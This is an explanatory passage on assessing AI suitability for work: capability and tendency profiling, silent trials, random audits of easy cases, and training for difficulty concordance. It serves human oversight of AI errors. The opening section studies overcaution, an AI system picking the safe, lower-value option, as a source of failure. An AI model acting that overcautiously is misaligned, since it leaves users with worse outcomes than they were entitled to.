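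Measuring abilities alone may also be insufficient. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) examines tendencies such as caution, where too much or too little can cause failure. One question offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, at $15. An overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, even if both can do the multiplication. Forecasts were more accurate when they used both tendencies and abilities than when they used either alone. But the researchers had pushed the models towards one extreme or the other, so the gain could be smaller for a system in normal use.

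### Asking staff what their work demands

Most organisations have no collection of rated questions that resembles their own work. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) instead ask employees what their jobs demand, rather than whether AI could do a task. Employees know their own jobs, whose demands change slowly, and the researchers can compare one description of a job with any number of AI systems. Employees are poorly placed to predict how an unfamiliar kind of system will perform, and any prediction may be out of date after the next release.

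The questionnaire covered employees' own jobs, so nobody had to imagine what would be hard for a machine and project human ideas of difficulty onto it. The researchers used 410 responses from employees in six fields, including warehouse work, programming and client care. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, researching or building rapport. For each activity, they then picked the five most essential of 18 mental capabilities and divided 100 points among them.

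Prunty and colleagues profiled the AI systems by giving three Google models and three OpenAI models up to 19,535 benchmark questions. Two language models had rated these questions for the same capabilities. Their ratings did not agree for two of the capabilities, so the researchers dropped those two and merged the other 16 into eight groups.

A system's suitability for an activity is the average of the system's capabilities, weighted by the employees' points. On the study's logarithmic scale, the six systems averaged about 4.0 for language and 2.0 for planning. An activity that was 70% language and 30% planning would score 0.7 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 3.4, and one that was 30% language and 70% planning would score 2.6.

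These scores show relative fit, not the probability of success or whether a system reaches the level a task needs. Prunty and colleagues' questionnaire measures how much a job relies on each capability, but not how much skill the job demands. Drawing up a café's weekly rota and an airline's timetable might both be mostly planning, in which case they would get the same score. The researchers present the scores as a way to choose candidates for a pilot, not as a substitute for one.

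The employees' answers had little effect on which system was most suitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, because nearly every activity relied on the same core abilities of memory, language and planning.

The questionnaire can also reproduce the blind spot behind Moravec's paradox. The systems scored lowest on average for object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. Employees seldom chose it, plausibly because people do it without noticing. A capability that nobody chooses gets no weight, so the suitability score can leave out a system's worst weakness. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect account of what a task demands of a person might not describe how an AI system does it. They checked that their statistics could recover the known abilities of 20 simulated systems, but have not yet compared the suitability scores with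 results at work.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system receives real cases and records its answers, while people do the work as usual without seeing those answers. This requires no theory of difficulty, because the trial covers the cases the organisation actually gets, including those that look too easy to test.

The Danish study of chest X-rays did something similar with old records, which were enough to show, before any patient depended on the software, how serious its misses were.

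The main cost of the trial is labour, because the system saves no work while the trial runs, though the organisation is already paying for it. An expert must also settle the disagreements, which means reviewing 120 cases if the system and the staff differ on 4% of 3,000. The trial does not reveal mistakes that both make. Its result also applies only to the version of the system tested, but a hospital can run each new version on its stored X-rays, which makes later trials much cheaper than the first.

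Silent trials work less well when the system's actions change what happens next. A driving system in a silent trial can record that it would have turned left, but if the human driver goes straight, nobody finds out how the turn would have ended. A chatbot has the same problem, because a patient's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply. The organisation then needs simulations or supervised use, and it matters more that the stages of deployment are ordered cautiously.

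When work arrives as separate cases, a silent trial can refute the last premise for common failures, but not for very rare ones, because by the rule of three, testing for those would take too many cases.

### Random audits of easy cases

Once a system is in use, checking a few easy cases at random takes less work and still measures how often it fails on them. In the insurance example, a reviewer who checks only the 200 hard claims catches 16 errors but learns nothing about the 800 easy ones. If the reviewer instead uses 20 of the 200 checks on easy claims picked at random, the expected catch falls from 16 errors to 15.2, a loss of less than one error per 1,000 claims. After three such batches, the reviewer has checked 60 easy claims and has a 91% chance of having found at least one error among them.

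An audit is useful mainly because it can show the company that easy claims go wrong, so the company can change which claims it checks. The audit itself stops few errors, and it is slow to detect rare failures. If one easy claim in 1,000 were wrong, a reviewer who checked 20 per batch would need about 150 batches to have a 95% chance of seeing an error, even if they recognized every wrong claim they checked.

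The weakness of random audits is again that auditors may stop paying attention. An auditor could decide each claim before seeing the system's answer, which takes longer but prevents them from approving the answer without checking the claim. The rest of the case for random audits is simple arithmetic, but a trial would have to show how well auditors maintain their standards when the system is almost always right.

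### Training for difficulty concordance

Developers could also try to change the system to match people's expectations. They could train it with heavier penalties for errors on tasks that people find easy, or choose between versions of a model partly by how rarely each fails such tasks. The aim is to increase difficulty concordance, so that the remaining errors occur on tasks where people already look for them.

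A system that makes more errors could still be the better choice if more of them fall in cases that people check. Suppose system A gets 16 of 800 easy cases and 40 of 200 hard ones wrong, while system B gets 2 easy cases and 70 hard ones wrong. B makes 72 errors and A makes 56. If a reviewer checks all the hard cases but none of the easy ones, and catches 80% of the errors in them, 24 of A's errors and 16 of B's get through.

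There is little evidence that developers can do this. Training can change which tasks a model gets wrong, but in the 2024 study it lowered concordance. Nezhurina and colleagues' experiment with a small model suggests that training a model on known easy questions may correct its answers only to those questions, and Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that more training on easy material could make a model somewhat worse at hard material.

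The method also needs data on how often people fail a very wide range of tasks, which is expensive to collect. Any buyer with suitable cases can run a silent trial or an audit, but concordance training is mostly up to the developer. It also helps only if people check the hard cases, but users of AI agents mostly decide what to check based on the stakes.
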